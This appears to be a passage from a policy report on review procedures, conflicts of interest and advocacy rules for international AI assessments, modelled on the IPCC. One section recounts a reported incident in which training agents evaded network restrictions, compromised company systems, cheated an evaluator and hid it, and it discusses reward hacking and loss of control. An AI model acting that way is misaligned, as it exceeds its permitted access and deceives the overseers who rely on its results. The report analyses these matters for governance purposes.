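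The committee recommended that the IPCC encourage review editors to use their full authority to make authors consider comments and to make sure the text reflected real controversies. It also recommended that review editors write a summary of the most significant issues reviewers had raised, soon after a review closed. Authors would answer those issues in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and send no written answer to comments on spelling or style.

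The IPCC adopted most of the council's recommendations in October 2010 and strengthened its review procedures over the following year. But encouraging review editors to use their authority is a fairly weak remedy, because they are volunteers, often from the same small field as the authors, and they had failed to use the authority they already had. Ranking the comments seems more promising because it changes how they spend their time.

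### What ranking does to the workload

Suppose an AI assessment receives 6,000 comments on a draft and has 12 review editors, who have 20 working days to check them. Each editor gets 500 comments, or 25 a day. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that leaves 18 minutes to read each comment, find the passage, look up any source and decide whether the authors' reply deals with the point. That is far too little time for a dispute about whether a test measured what the authors think it measured, although minor comments, such as those about a missing comma, need much less.

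The 12 editors have 1,800 hours between them. Now suppose they begin by sorting all 6,000 comments, at two minutes each, and find that half are editorial and a tenth are significant. They could then divide their time like this:

| Task | Comments | Time on each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 6,000 | 2 minutes | 200 |
| Significant comments | 600 | 2 hours | 1,200 |
| Other comments of substance | 2,400 | 10 minutes | 400 |
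| Editorial comments | 3,000 | None after sorting | 0 |

With the same people and deadline, the time available for each significant comment rises from 18 minutes to two hours. In two hours an editor can get hold of a paper, read the relevant part and ask the authors why they have not cited it. The authors also no longer have to write 3,000 replies about punctuation.

Editors may mistake an important comment for a minor one. The Japanese government's question about the words "very high" could easily pass for a query about style. Editors should therefore rank comments by what would have to change if the reviewer were right. A comment is significant, however mildly worded, if it would require a change to a finding, a number, a date or a stated level of confidence. Both glacier comments would have ranked at the top under this test.

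Two quick checks would help. A second editor could reread a random 5 per cent of the 5,400 comments outside the top group, which would take nine hours for 270 comments at two minutes each. The organisers could also ask each reviewer to mark the three comments that matter most to them. If the 6,000 comments came from 200 reviewers, the list would contain up to 600 comments. Editors should still be free to add to it, because reviewers do not always know which of their comments is about a serious mistake.

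### Three powers a review editor could have

Ranking review comments brings the important ones to an editor's attention, but the authors may still refuse to act on them. An assessment therefore needs rules on what the editor can do if they refuse.

| Power | How it works | Effect on the 2035 claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The editor tells the authors what to reconsider, and they decide | None, if the authors ignore the advice | Depends on the authors' goodwill and spare time |
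| Publish a dissent | The editor adds a signed note that the authors have not answered an objection | The claim appears with a warning | Readers of the summary may never see the note |
| Block a passage | The passage stays out until the editor agrees to it | The claim stays out | One person can suppress a sound finding |

Advice from review editors is enough for most disagreements, and it keeps authors responsible for the text. In 2007 it failed when the authors were overloaded, as people writing AI assessments normally are.

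A published dissent takes little effort and is hard to abuse, because the authors keep their sentence, the editor's objection goes on the record, and readers can judge between them. The prospect of a dissent may also prompt authors to read a paper they had been putting off. IPCC review editors already have something similar in the annex for unresolved differences, but few ministers read annexes. The dissent should therefore appear beside the disputed passage, and also in the summary if the claim is repeated there.

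Letting editors block text is the surest protection against unsupported sentences but also the most dangerous of the three options, particularly in a field with as little agreement as AI. An editor who thought loss of control over AI systems was science fiction could remove every passage on the subject, while one who thought it imminent could remove every reassuring passage. Governments and companies would soon realise that choosing the editors mattered more than choosing the authors.

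A narrower power to block avoids most of this. An editor could hold a passage only if the authors had not produced a source that supports it or had not answered a significant comment. The chair could overrule the editor within, say, two working days, but would have to publish the reason. Under this rule, the glacier authors would have had to obtain Hewitt's paper and trace the date before their chapter could go out, but the editor could not have held the chapter over a disagreement with their conclusions.

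### Who reviews the AI Safety Report

A wide range of people and organisations review the AI Safety Report before publication. Besides advisers nominated by governments, the 2026 edition credits civil society reviewers, including the Royal Society, the research organisation RAND and the Mozilla Foundation, and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists a separate group of "informal reviewers", including the labour economist David Autor.

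Reviewers from the companies can correct mistakes about their own products that nobody else could spot, but they also have a financial interest in the result. An organiser should invite their comments and let everybody see what changes they asked for. The report names the reviewers but does not include their comments or the writers' replies, so an outsider cannot tell whether a reviewer raised a point like Fowler's, or whether a writer promised to look into it later and forgot.

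Bengio has the final say as Chair or, according to Bengio and colleagues' description of the second edition, the experts have it collectively. A single person with the final say can settle disagreements quickly, which is an advantage for an annual report. But the Chair also picks the writers, so a reviewer who thinks a writer has dismissed an objection has to appeal to the person who chose that writer. An outside editor with the right to publish a dissent would solve this while leaving the final decision with the Chair. Publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies would be even easier, since the secretariat presumably has most of them on file.

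### What review the UN Panel's first report had

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report 120 days after its first meeting. In its account of how it wrote the report, the Panel mentions only its own meetings. It describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that most such consultation had yet to happen. It credits its members, secretariat staff and donors, but no outside reviewers. The Panel says in its FAQ that it may consult external experts informally, but not whom it has consulted or about what.

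So the Panel describes no outside review of the July report in either place. Members may well have shown drafts to colleagues, and 40 experts from different fields can catch many of one another's mistakes. But they all worked on the same document to the same deadline, and they missed the slip about "unilateral" agreement and the miscalculated rise in Firefox repairs. Diplomats at the General Assembly met for a briefing on the Panel on 19 June, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), but hearing a briefing is very different from reading a draft closely and sending in comments.

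The UN Panel could not have run a full IPCC review in 120 days. One round of expert comments, at the IPCC's six-week minimum, would have taken 42 of those days before the authors had responded. The IPCC also has far more people to share the work. Its sixth assessment had more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, according to a working paper published by SWP (2025), a German institute for international affairs. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had warned that an AI assessment could not be inclusive, rigorous and fast at once, and so recommended several complementary efforts. The UN Panel had to be fast because the Global Dialogue had a fixed date.

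The Panel could still have managed a smaller review by sending only the executive summary and the boxes to 20 outside readers for ten days. New readers notice things that authors no longer see, so they would probably have pointed out the missing references in the box on cyber capabilities.

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), which appeared within a week of the Panel's report, asked the Panel to publish its method, records of its deliberations and its responses to expert feedback. The responses are the most useful of the three and the least awkward to publish. Members may stop speaking freely in meetings if they know that every remark will appear online, but reviewers' comments and authors' replies are written for others to read.

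The Panel has room to set up a proper review. Tony Oweke points out for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so the resolution that created it left the rules of procedure open. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules. Leaving the rules open has its dangers, but it also means that the Panel could probably appoint review editors without waiting for 193 governments to agree on their role. It would do better to recruit them from outside, because using 12 of its own members would leave it without almost a third of its authors.

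### The September brief as a test of fast publication

The Panel's first thematic brief had an even tighter timetable. It came out on 21 September and covered the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which took place between May and July 2026. Oweke had observed in June that thematic briefs would receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when the agents got round restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and a second company. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on disclosures by both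 companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

The Panel treats the incident as a warning about one route to loss of control, in which training gives an agent a goal that its developers did not intend. By loss of control, the Panel means that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This route can start with reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task properly, or with reward tampering, where it interferes with the scoring itself. The Panel finds that a more capable agent may be better at discovering loopholes and hiding what it has done. Stopping the agents this summer therefore does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

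The brief is otherwise cautious. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar dangers and leaves the choice to governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), is less restrained. It states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a large conclusion to draw from one incident. It also prints one sentence of a member's quotation twice, in slightly different lengths.

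Two weeks later, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) raised a serious objection, arguing that the Panel had presented a company's failure as unexplained machine behaviour. According to the paper, the system did what its developers had built it to do, because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, making harmful shortcuts the logical result. The paper also asks why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief, and why it concentrated on technical fixes when the law can already hold companies liable for the damage they cause.

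Tucker and colleagues' best evidence is the brief's wording. The Panel explains in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. But it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group, and it compares their written reasoning to motivated reasoning in humans. Tucker and colleagues are right that these passages go beyond shorthand for observable behaviour. A review editor could have sent both back and asked the Panel either to describe only what the agents did or to defend the stronger reading.

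They are less persuasive on the company's responsibility. The Panel's disclaimer traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access, and its press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. The brief also explains why civil liability is hard to apply to advanced AI, for instance because a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable care. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. However the agents' notes are interpreted, the agents crossed boundaries that were supposed to hold and harmed a company outside the experiment. Poor security and poor alignment can also both contribute to the same accident.

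The Panel had strong reasons to publish quickly. World leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, and two days after the release Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. If the Panel had saved its findings for the next annual report, governments would have waited until about May 2027, relying in the meantime on the companies' own accounts and press coverage of them. The brief also rested on firmer evidence than the cyber box in the July report, because METR had investigated the incident independently.

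Neither the web page nor the press release mentions any outside reviewer, and speed does not explain the omission. The Panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version", which at the UN normally means that the organisation's language editors have not finished with a document. A reader might take the label as a warning that the science is provisional, but it does not indicate whether an independent specialist has checked the findings. The Panel promises to post updated versions at the same address, which will help with corrections, but governments will have used the first version by then.

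The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed that a UN panel release its ad hoc reports first as preliminary drafts. "Preliminary draft" would be a more honest label for a brief that outsiders have not reviewed, especially if the brief gave a closing date for comments and named the person who would answer them.

### Choosing reviewers who disagree with the authors

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson published their objections after governments had received the brief. The three would have been more useful to the Panel as reviewers. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so it would have been hard to dismiss her as an opponent of the project. If she had sent in the same criticisms two weeks before the release, the authors could have fixed the wording, explained their choice of case and given corporate negligence more space, or they could have rejected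 all the criticisms and published their reasons. She might still have written the article, but she would have had to respond to those reasons.

Authors asked to suggest reviewers tend to name people they respect, who often share their assumptions. Such reviewers are good at finding slips but often fail to notice that a whole chapter rests on a premise that others reject. This is a bigger problem for AI assessments than it was for the IPCC's physical science chapters. In 2007 very few climate scientists rejected the main finding on warming, whereas an AI specialist who thinks talk of "misalignment" is confused may have a colleague who thinks misalignment is the most important problem in the world.

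The review editor should pick some of the reviewers, and the authors should have no veto. A workable rule is to send every headline finding to at least one qualified person who has argued against it in print. Requiring a published argument keeps out people who merely dislike the conclusion, and it lets the editor see the objection beforehand. The authors have to answer the reviewer's argument, but they don't have to accept it or compromise. If they can't answer it, they should lower their stated confidence.

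For the September brief, five people might have been enough:

- a security engineer who regarded the incident as an ordinary failure of containment
- a lawyer who works on product liability
- a researcher who doubts that an agent's written reasoning reveals its motives
- an expert on accident investigation in aviation
- a specialist in AI alignment who had no part in METR's investigation

Suppose each reviewer sent 20 comments, in the same proportions as in the larger example. The editor would need 30 hours, or four working days, to sort the 100 comments, examine ten significant ones for two hours each and check 40 others for ten minutes each. If the reviewers had five working days beforehand, the review would take nine in total, provided the authors answered comments as they arrived. If the Panel had finished its draft by Monday 7 September, it could have completed the review on Thursday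 17 September and published on the 21st as planned, with the comments and replies attached.

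## Managing conflicts of interest and independence

In 2010 the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders, authors or technical staff. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a contributor's judgement or give reasonable grounds to suspect bias. Reviewers who check an author's argument cannot check for ties such as shareholdings. Suspicion alone can do damage. When newspapers accused the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of profiting from his outside posts, the IPCC had no declaration of his interests to point to. An accountants' review did not support the accusation.

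### The IPCC's 2011 policy

Shapiro's committee asked for a rigorous policy covering everyone directly involved in preparing reports. The IPCC adopted one in Abu Dhabi in May 2011 and agreed on how to apply it in Kampala that November. The policy works like this:

1. Candidates for the bureau, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff of the technical support units fill in a form before they start. They list current interests that are significant and relevant, such as jobs, consultancies, investments, patents and research money from companies, and they report changes every year.
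2. Candidates for the bureau send the form to the secretariat. Authors and review editors send it to their working group's technical support unit.
3. The working group's bureau judges the authors and review editors. A Conflict of Interest Committee judges members of the IPCC's bureau and takes difficult cases. It consists of the elected members of the executive committee and two legal experts from the IPCC's parent organisations.
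4. Anyone with a conflict has to resolve it, for example by selling shares, or give up the role. The IPCC can make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique and whose conflict it can manage, but it then has to disclose the conflict publicly.

All other forms stay confidential.

The IPCC's conflict of interest policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, which it treats as a strongly held point of view. A scientist who has argued for years that sea levels will rise quickly may be biased, but gains nothing if the chapter supports that view. The IPCC manages bias by putting authors with different views on the same team, and reserves its disclosure forms for conflicts of interest.

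Confidential disclosure forms are easier for volunteers to accept, but outsiders have to trust that somebody read them properly. The people who judge an author's form also helped choose that author, so they have a reason to overlook problems.

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publish more about their experts' interests than the IPCC does. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares the three systems. The IPCC has a committee review confidential conflict-of-interest forms, while the WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the EMA puts each expert's form in a searchable database. The EMA also uses the forms to decide which tasks an expert may take on.

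For conflicts of interest, an AI assessment has more in common with the medicines agency than with the IPCC. The agency's experts judge a named company's drug, so a reader can check whether an expert has declared an interest in that company. Most IPCC chapters cover whole sectors, and an author's few shares in an electricity company would rarely be relevant to a particular sentence. AI assessments repeatedly discuss products from a handful of companies. Publishing the declarations might deter some good candidates, particularly in countries where it is dangerous to look rich, but the form could name the companies and leave out the amounts.

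### Company posts on the UN Panel

Governments disagreed about a good deal when they negotiated the UN Panel, but according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations they widely agreed on protecting it from big technology companies. He doubts that it will work, since four of the 40 members have their main job at such a company in the United States. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page shows who they are:

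- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells business software, and a professor at Stanford.

If companies of every size and country are included, the count rises to at least eight members. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank in Russia, and Román Orús is chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, which he co-founded. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Three more members, including Jian Wang, who started Alibaba Cloud, founded or co-founded technology ventures, but it is unclear from their biographies whether they still own any part of those ventures. The biographies are a few lines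 long and do not cover shares, consultancy fees or research grants.

The Panel's July report repeated a trade magazine's figures for a health assistant made by Sber, Neznamov's employer. Nothing suggests that he was involved in the passage, but readers can't tell. A published record of which members had stayed out of which passages would have protected both him and the readers.

At the General Assembly's briefing on 19 June 2026, the EU asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep members' employers away from the Panel's internal discussions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The developing countries' bloc also asked how the Panel would avoid conflicts of interest.

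The EU has a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. Under the EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), an expert may not, at any time during their term, work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The same rule would remove the four members with American employers from the UN Panel, and very probably Neznamov and Orús too.

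The UN Panel would lose people who have seen how large companies build and test AI systems. These people know which test results engineers take seriously, what records a company is likely to hold, and when an announcement is mostly marketing. An outsider can learn some of this, but slowly, and the Panel had three months to write its report.

Even so, the UN Panel gets less from its company members than it might, because none of the eight works at OpenAI or Anthropic, the developers at the centre of the September brief and the cyber box. On those subjects, the Panel appears influenced by industry without having much inside knowledge. Its company members aren't disinterested either, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic. A disclosure form that asked only for a member's employer would miss both connections.

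Banning company employees would not eliminate industry influence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the European Commission will be unable to manage conflicts of interest on the EU's panel. It also warns that companies could overturn the panel's decisions in court, as happened in a pharmaceuticals case. The UN Panel faces only the first problem because it makes no decisions that a company could challenge. If the council is right about academics' funding, professors need to publish their interests as much as company employees do.

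As a compromise, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed in 2025 that each working group include up to three experts with ties to industry, and that a separate industry council advise on new risks and trends. The cap is too generous for a body as small as the UN Panel. Its 40 members chose among seven working groups, an average of fewer than six per group, so three would be about half. The advisory council is the better part of the proposal, because it lets companies supply information without writing the assessment.

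### Donors

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on the fortune of eBay's founder, and says it could not have done its work without their money and in-kind support. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report does not state the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support was money and how much was in kind.

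These details would change how a reader judges the donations. A donor who pays for translation has little opportunity to affect the findings, while one who pays the drafting staff's salaries has more. Spain is a donor, and the Panel held its only in-person working retreat in Madrid in April. If Spain provided a conference centre, hardly anyone would object, and the Panel could settle the question by disclosing this in one line.

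At the June briefing, Bengio asked the governments in the room to keep paying for such meetings. He had little choice, since the Panel depends on contributions. But asking governments for travel money is awkward for scientists who are assessing how well governments handle AI. With a multi-year budget, they wouldn't have to ask before each report.

The AI Safety Report has depended heavily on one government. In April 2025 Britain announced that it would give a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the reason was practical, since Bengio wanted a research and writing staff responsible to him as Chair and his institute could hire one. The government prepared the conflicts assessment that the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment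 or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, which houses the report's secretariat. The fund awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to a project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government told the Lords that the board plays no part in choosing grants, but did not answer the question about what interests board members had declared or who had stepped aside. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing, but complains that each institution checks its own decision and none considers the roles together.

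That complaint is fair, and addressing it would not require a new global authority. A person who chairs one assessment and co-chairs another could publish a single list of posts, grants and contracts for both assessments to link to. The British arrangements are more open than the UN Panel's, at least about amounts, because anyone can look up the two sums.

The most serious public allegation about the UN Panel's donors appeared on 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts". That one quoted word does not establish what the UN conceded, which people or donors it meant, or whether anyone had already dealt with the problem. Readers who have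 not seen the UN's full reply should treat this as an allegation.

The usual remedies leave a gap, because members' declarations will not reveal whether a donor to the assessment also has money in an AI developer. An assessment should therefore ask private donors to declare their holdings in AI companies, and should publish the answers beside the size of each gift. Disclosing a funder's interests need not be hard. The website that published Tucker and colleagues' article has itself received money from the Omidyar Network and says so in one sentence below the article.

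### What governments gain and change through line-by-line approval

Governments can influence the IPCC more directly through line-by-line approval of report summaries than through funding. Delegates propose changes to a sentence, authors advise whether the underlying chapters support them, and the meeting moves to the next sentence once no government objects.

In *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, Hai (2025) studied these negotiations for the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments and recorded which countries supported or opposed individual statements. He argues that the resulting summaries both describe the science and serve as international political agreements, which helps explain why governments find them hard to disown.

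Requiring governments to approve IPCC summaries means losing some of the content. During approval of the sixth assessment, China proposed replacing "the phase-out of fossil fuels" with weaker wording about coal and subsidies. Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove the phrase, and the final summary on limiting climate change did not call for a phase-out. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate talks, said there was "no science" behind demands for one, and its spokesperson described this as quoting the science. Because governments had removed the wording, one of them could cite its absence as a scientific finding.

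Hai's main result is a reason for caution about using the same procedure for AI. He expected large polluters to agree more when the science was uncertain, because they could settle on weaker wording, and to argue about who should bear the cost when the science was firm. The data fit this pattern, although he calls the evidence only suggestive. The United States and China are rivals, but companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, so both governments might prefer mild wording about an uncertain danger from those models. Much of what an AI assessment has to report is uncertain.

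Governments commit to less under the terms of the *International AI Safety Report*. The advisers they nominate are meant to promote the findings at home, but that is a job for one official and doesn't bind the government. The UN Panel could recover some of the lost commitment by inviting governments to respond to each annual report in writing within, say, 60 days. Governments would have to take a position on the findings but could not edit them.

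Governments still influence the UN Panel through appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. Other members have public roles in their own countries. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for the government of Japan, which is also a donor. Such ties should be disclosed on a published form, but they shouldn't disqualify members, because senior scientists normally advise governments and a panel that excluded all who did would lose many of its best candidates.

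### The July 2026 critique

Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel asks the public to trust its members as scientists without showing how it protects their independence. They neither claim that anyone has captured the Panel nor doubt its members' integrity.

The Panel does have some safeguards. A July 2025 draft of its founding resolution required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest (United Nations, 2025). According to the Panel's FAQ, members have a similar duty and serve in a personal capacity. As UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the organisation without being on its staff, they have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise does not cover conflicts arising from a member's shares, grants or job prospects.

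Kahl gives the UN more credit, saying that it assessed declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal, where a member takes no part in a decision. If so, the Panel did more than its critics realised and has gained nothing by not disclosing it.

The table sets the five demands beside what the Panel has described publicly.

| Demand | What the Panel has | What is still missing |
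|---|---|---|
| Publish the method for choosing priorities and reaching conclusions | "Broad consensus", and an outline of the working groups given to the General Assembly | A threshold for consensus and a rule for minority views |
| Publish records of deliberations and replies to experts | Open access for members to one another's drafts and meetings | Records that outsiders can read |
| Show disagreement and how strong the evidence is | A list of open questions, and some competing estimates from the literature | The members' own disagreements |
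| Publish interests and funding, and manage them through a standing committee | Compulsory disclosure, named donors and, according to Kahl, checks before nomination | Published forms, amounts, conditions and a committee |
| Pool donations and separate the science from the secretariat | No UN approval of findings; three drafting staff who answer to the Panel on substance | A pooled fund, and similar protection for other UN staff |

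The fourth demand is the most urgent and the easiest to meet. Tucker and colleagues assign it to member states and the UN secretariat, but Panel members could publish their own declarations immediately, without permission. The standing committee would take longer to set up, but it is worth having because a check before nomination in early 2026 cannot detect a consultancy that a Panel member accepts that autumn. At least some of the committee's members should come from outside the Panel, or colleagues will be judging colleagues, as they do at the IPCC.

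Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, gave critics of how it handles disagreement some evidence when she told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center". She called the report the floor of their concern rather than the ceiling. That description assumes that every member who gave way was more worried than the report suggests. Some may have found it too alarming, and readers can't tell how many members were on each side. A footnote giving the number of members who dissented from a headline finding, and their reasons, would be more informative to governments than the phrase "broad consensus".

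Tucker and colleagues also suspect that the report concentrates on the most advanced models and catastrophic risk because some prominent members work on those subjects. Under the IPCC's distinction this would be bias, and declaring shares would not reveal it. The way the Panel formed its groups may have contributed to it. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel as a whole chose the seven themes, and that members then ranked the groups and picked the one that suited their expertise. This puts people in each group who know its subject, but also people who already think it important. To offset this, the co-chairs could place one member in each group who had not asked to join it.

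The last demand is partly out of date. Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could filter the output of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but the Panel says in its FAQ that its findings need no UN approval. The critics could have made a stronger case about staff. The Panel's footnote about independence covers the three people who help with drafting, but the Panel also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, without explaining their duties. Oweke describes UN bodies lobbying governments for larger mandates on AI, so it would be useful for the Panel to explain what the rapporteurs do and who can overrule them.

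### A worked case: a member with shares in a developer

Suppose a professor on the panel owns $40,000 of shares in a company that develops large AI models. She knows more about testing such models than anyone else on the panel, and the co-chairs assign her to the six-person group writing the chapter on the company's latest ones. If the chapter somehow moved the share price by 5 per cent, she would gain or lose $2,000. Few professors would risk their reputation for that, but a newspaper that discovered the shares after publication would have a story that also involved the other five authors.

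**Disclosure.** She lists the shares on her form. If the form is confidential, the co-chairs know about them and can act, but readers don't know. If it is public, nobody can accuse her of hiding the shares, but the chapter stays as she wrote it, and readers have to guess how far to discount it and may guess badly. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough.

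If a specialist with ties to an AI company recuses herself from a chapter, the chapter may lose its best expert. The co-chairs then have to decide how far the recusal extends. Criticism of a rival could help her company as much as praise for its own model, so she would have to stay out of both. The company's products probably also appear in the chapters on jobs, health and security, and in the executive summary. On the UN Panel, members may read every group's drafts and attend every group's meetings, and a smaller group of volunteers makes urgent editorial decisions each week, so recusal from one chapter would achieve little there. The recusal has to cover every relevant passage in the report, and somebody has to keep a list of those passages.

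**Balanced authorship.** She stays, and the co-chairs add an author with no financial stake who has criticised the company's tests in print. Each checks the other's sentences, which protects well against slanted wording. This works less well if the second author knows much less about testing and defers to her. Balance can also fail when both authors have ties. Employees of two rival developers might disagree about whose model is safer but agree that governments should leave developers alone.

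The simplest solution is for this member to sell her shares before she starts, publicly disclose that she held them, and keep writing alongside the critic. If she cannot sell, perhaps because the company is private and nobody is allowed to buy the shares, she should give up drafting and answer the group's factual questions in writing. The review editor can then publish her answers with the other comments. This second arrangement also suits a company's employees, because selling shares would not remove the conflict created by their jobs.

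Neither solution addresses future interests. She may hope to work for the company in two years, but the IPCC's policy covers only current interests. An assessment could bar its authors from joining a developer for a year after publication, but experts who volunteer their time, as the IPCC's authors do, might reasonably refuse.

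## Keeping assessment apart from advocacy

Scientists can sell their shares before joining an assessment, but they will still have opinions about what governments should do. The IPCC therefore requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and both AI assessments have adopted the same rule.

### What the rule allows

The IPCC's governing principles ask authors to stay neutral on policy while dealing objectively with the science that bears on it. In practice, authors write conditional statements. They may write that emissions have to fall by a certain amount if governments want to hold warming to 2°C, but not that governments should choose that goal. An AI assessment can likewise report that outsiders cannot examine a closed model unless its developer gives them access, but it cannot recommend that governments force the developer to do so.

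Bengio defended the rule to reporters when the UN Panel released its first report on 1 July 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, he said that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. He also said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work, and that the UN had created the Global Dialogue to discuss policy.

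The rule is hard to follow. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that "proactive investment is needed" in a passage on how few of the world's languages and cultures AI systems reflect. That is a recommendation, although it doesn't name anyone who should pay. The Panel could have tied the investment to a goal instead, by writing that governments that want AI to work in most languages will have to pay for data that companies aren't collecting. Elsewhere it writes that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General has proposed, "may help". The wording is cautious, but a scientific panel should be especially careful about endorsing the ideas of the official who nominated its members.

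### The InterAcademy Council's advice to IPCC leaders

Many respondents to the questionnaire from Shapiro's committee complained that IPCC leaders had made public statements that looked like policy advocacy. The InterAcademy Council agreed that spokespersons had not always kept to the mandate, and warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". It advised leaders to avoid personal opinions when discussing the reports, because audiences might mistake them for the IPCC's position no matter how the speaker introduced them.

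In August 2009, Rajendra Pachauri told AFP that as IPCC chair he could take no position on a target of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, because the IPCC did not make recommendations. He added that as a human being he fully supported it. Although he had followed the IPCC's rule against making recommendations, the story was still that the UN's top climate scientist backed the target.

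The committee also disliked how much the IPCC relied on its chair to speak for it in public. Audiences might not realise that a large group had reached the findings together, and one person could not answer every journalist in time. In 2005 the IPCC had already paid a consultancy for a communications strategy, which advised it to let several people speak on its behalf and to keep their messages within the bounds of its reports. The committee, too, asked for guidelines on who could speak and how. Under the strategy the IPCC adopted in 2012, anyone speaking for it is to present the approved reports factually and avoid statements that could be taken for advocacy.

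### Three different complaints

People who accuse an assessment of advocacy may mean that a finding is biased, that the authors emphasised some true findings over others, or that one of the scientists campaigns in public, and each complaint needs its own evidence.

A finding is biased if its sources do not support it as worded. Someone with different views can check this by reading the same sources and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion. If the writer has campaigned on the issue, that is a reason to run this check but can't replace it.

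Selective emphasis is harder to detect because every sentence may be accurate. The Panel acknowledges in the July report's executive summary that it covers only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but does not explain how it decided which were pressing. If it published a criterion, such as the number of people affected or how hard the damage would be to reverse, critics would have something specific to dispute.

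Personal campaigning takes place outside the report and can leave its content unchanged. Any damage is to how readers receive the report. How much damage advocacy does is an empirical question, and the InterAcademy Council cited no study when it warned that advocacy could only hurt.

### Experiments on scientists who advocate

John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to see one of six versions of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In the mildest, the scientist reported a recent finding. In three others, he described the risks of climate change, weighed up possible policies, or called for action in general terms. In the last two, he backed a specific policy, either limits on carbon dioxide from power plants or more nuclear power stations.

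His credibility fell only when he called for nuclear power. It did not fall when he supported limits on power plants, which are just as specific a policy. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the six versions. The experiment therefore suggests that advocating some positions reduces a scientist's credibility, but it counts against the idea that all advocacy does.

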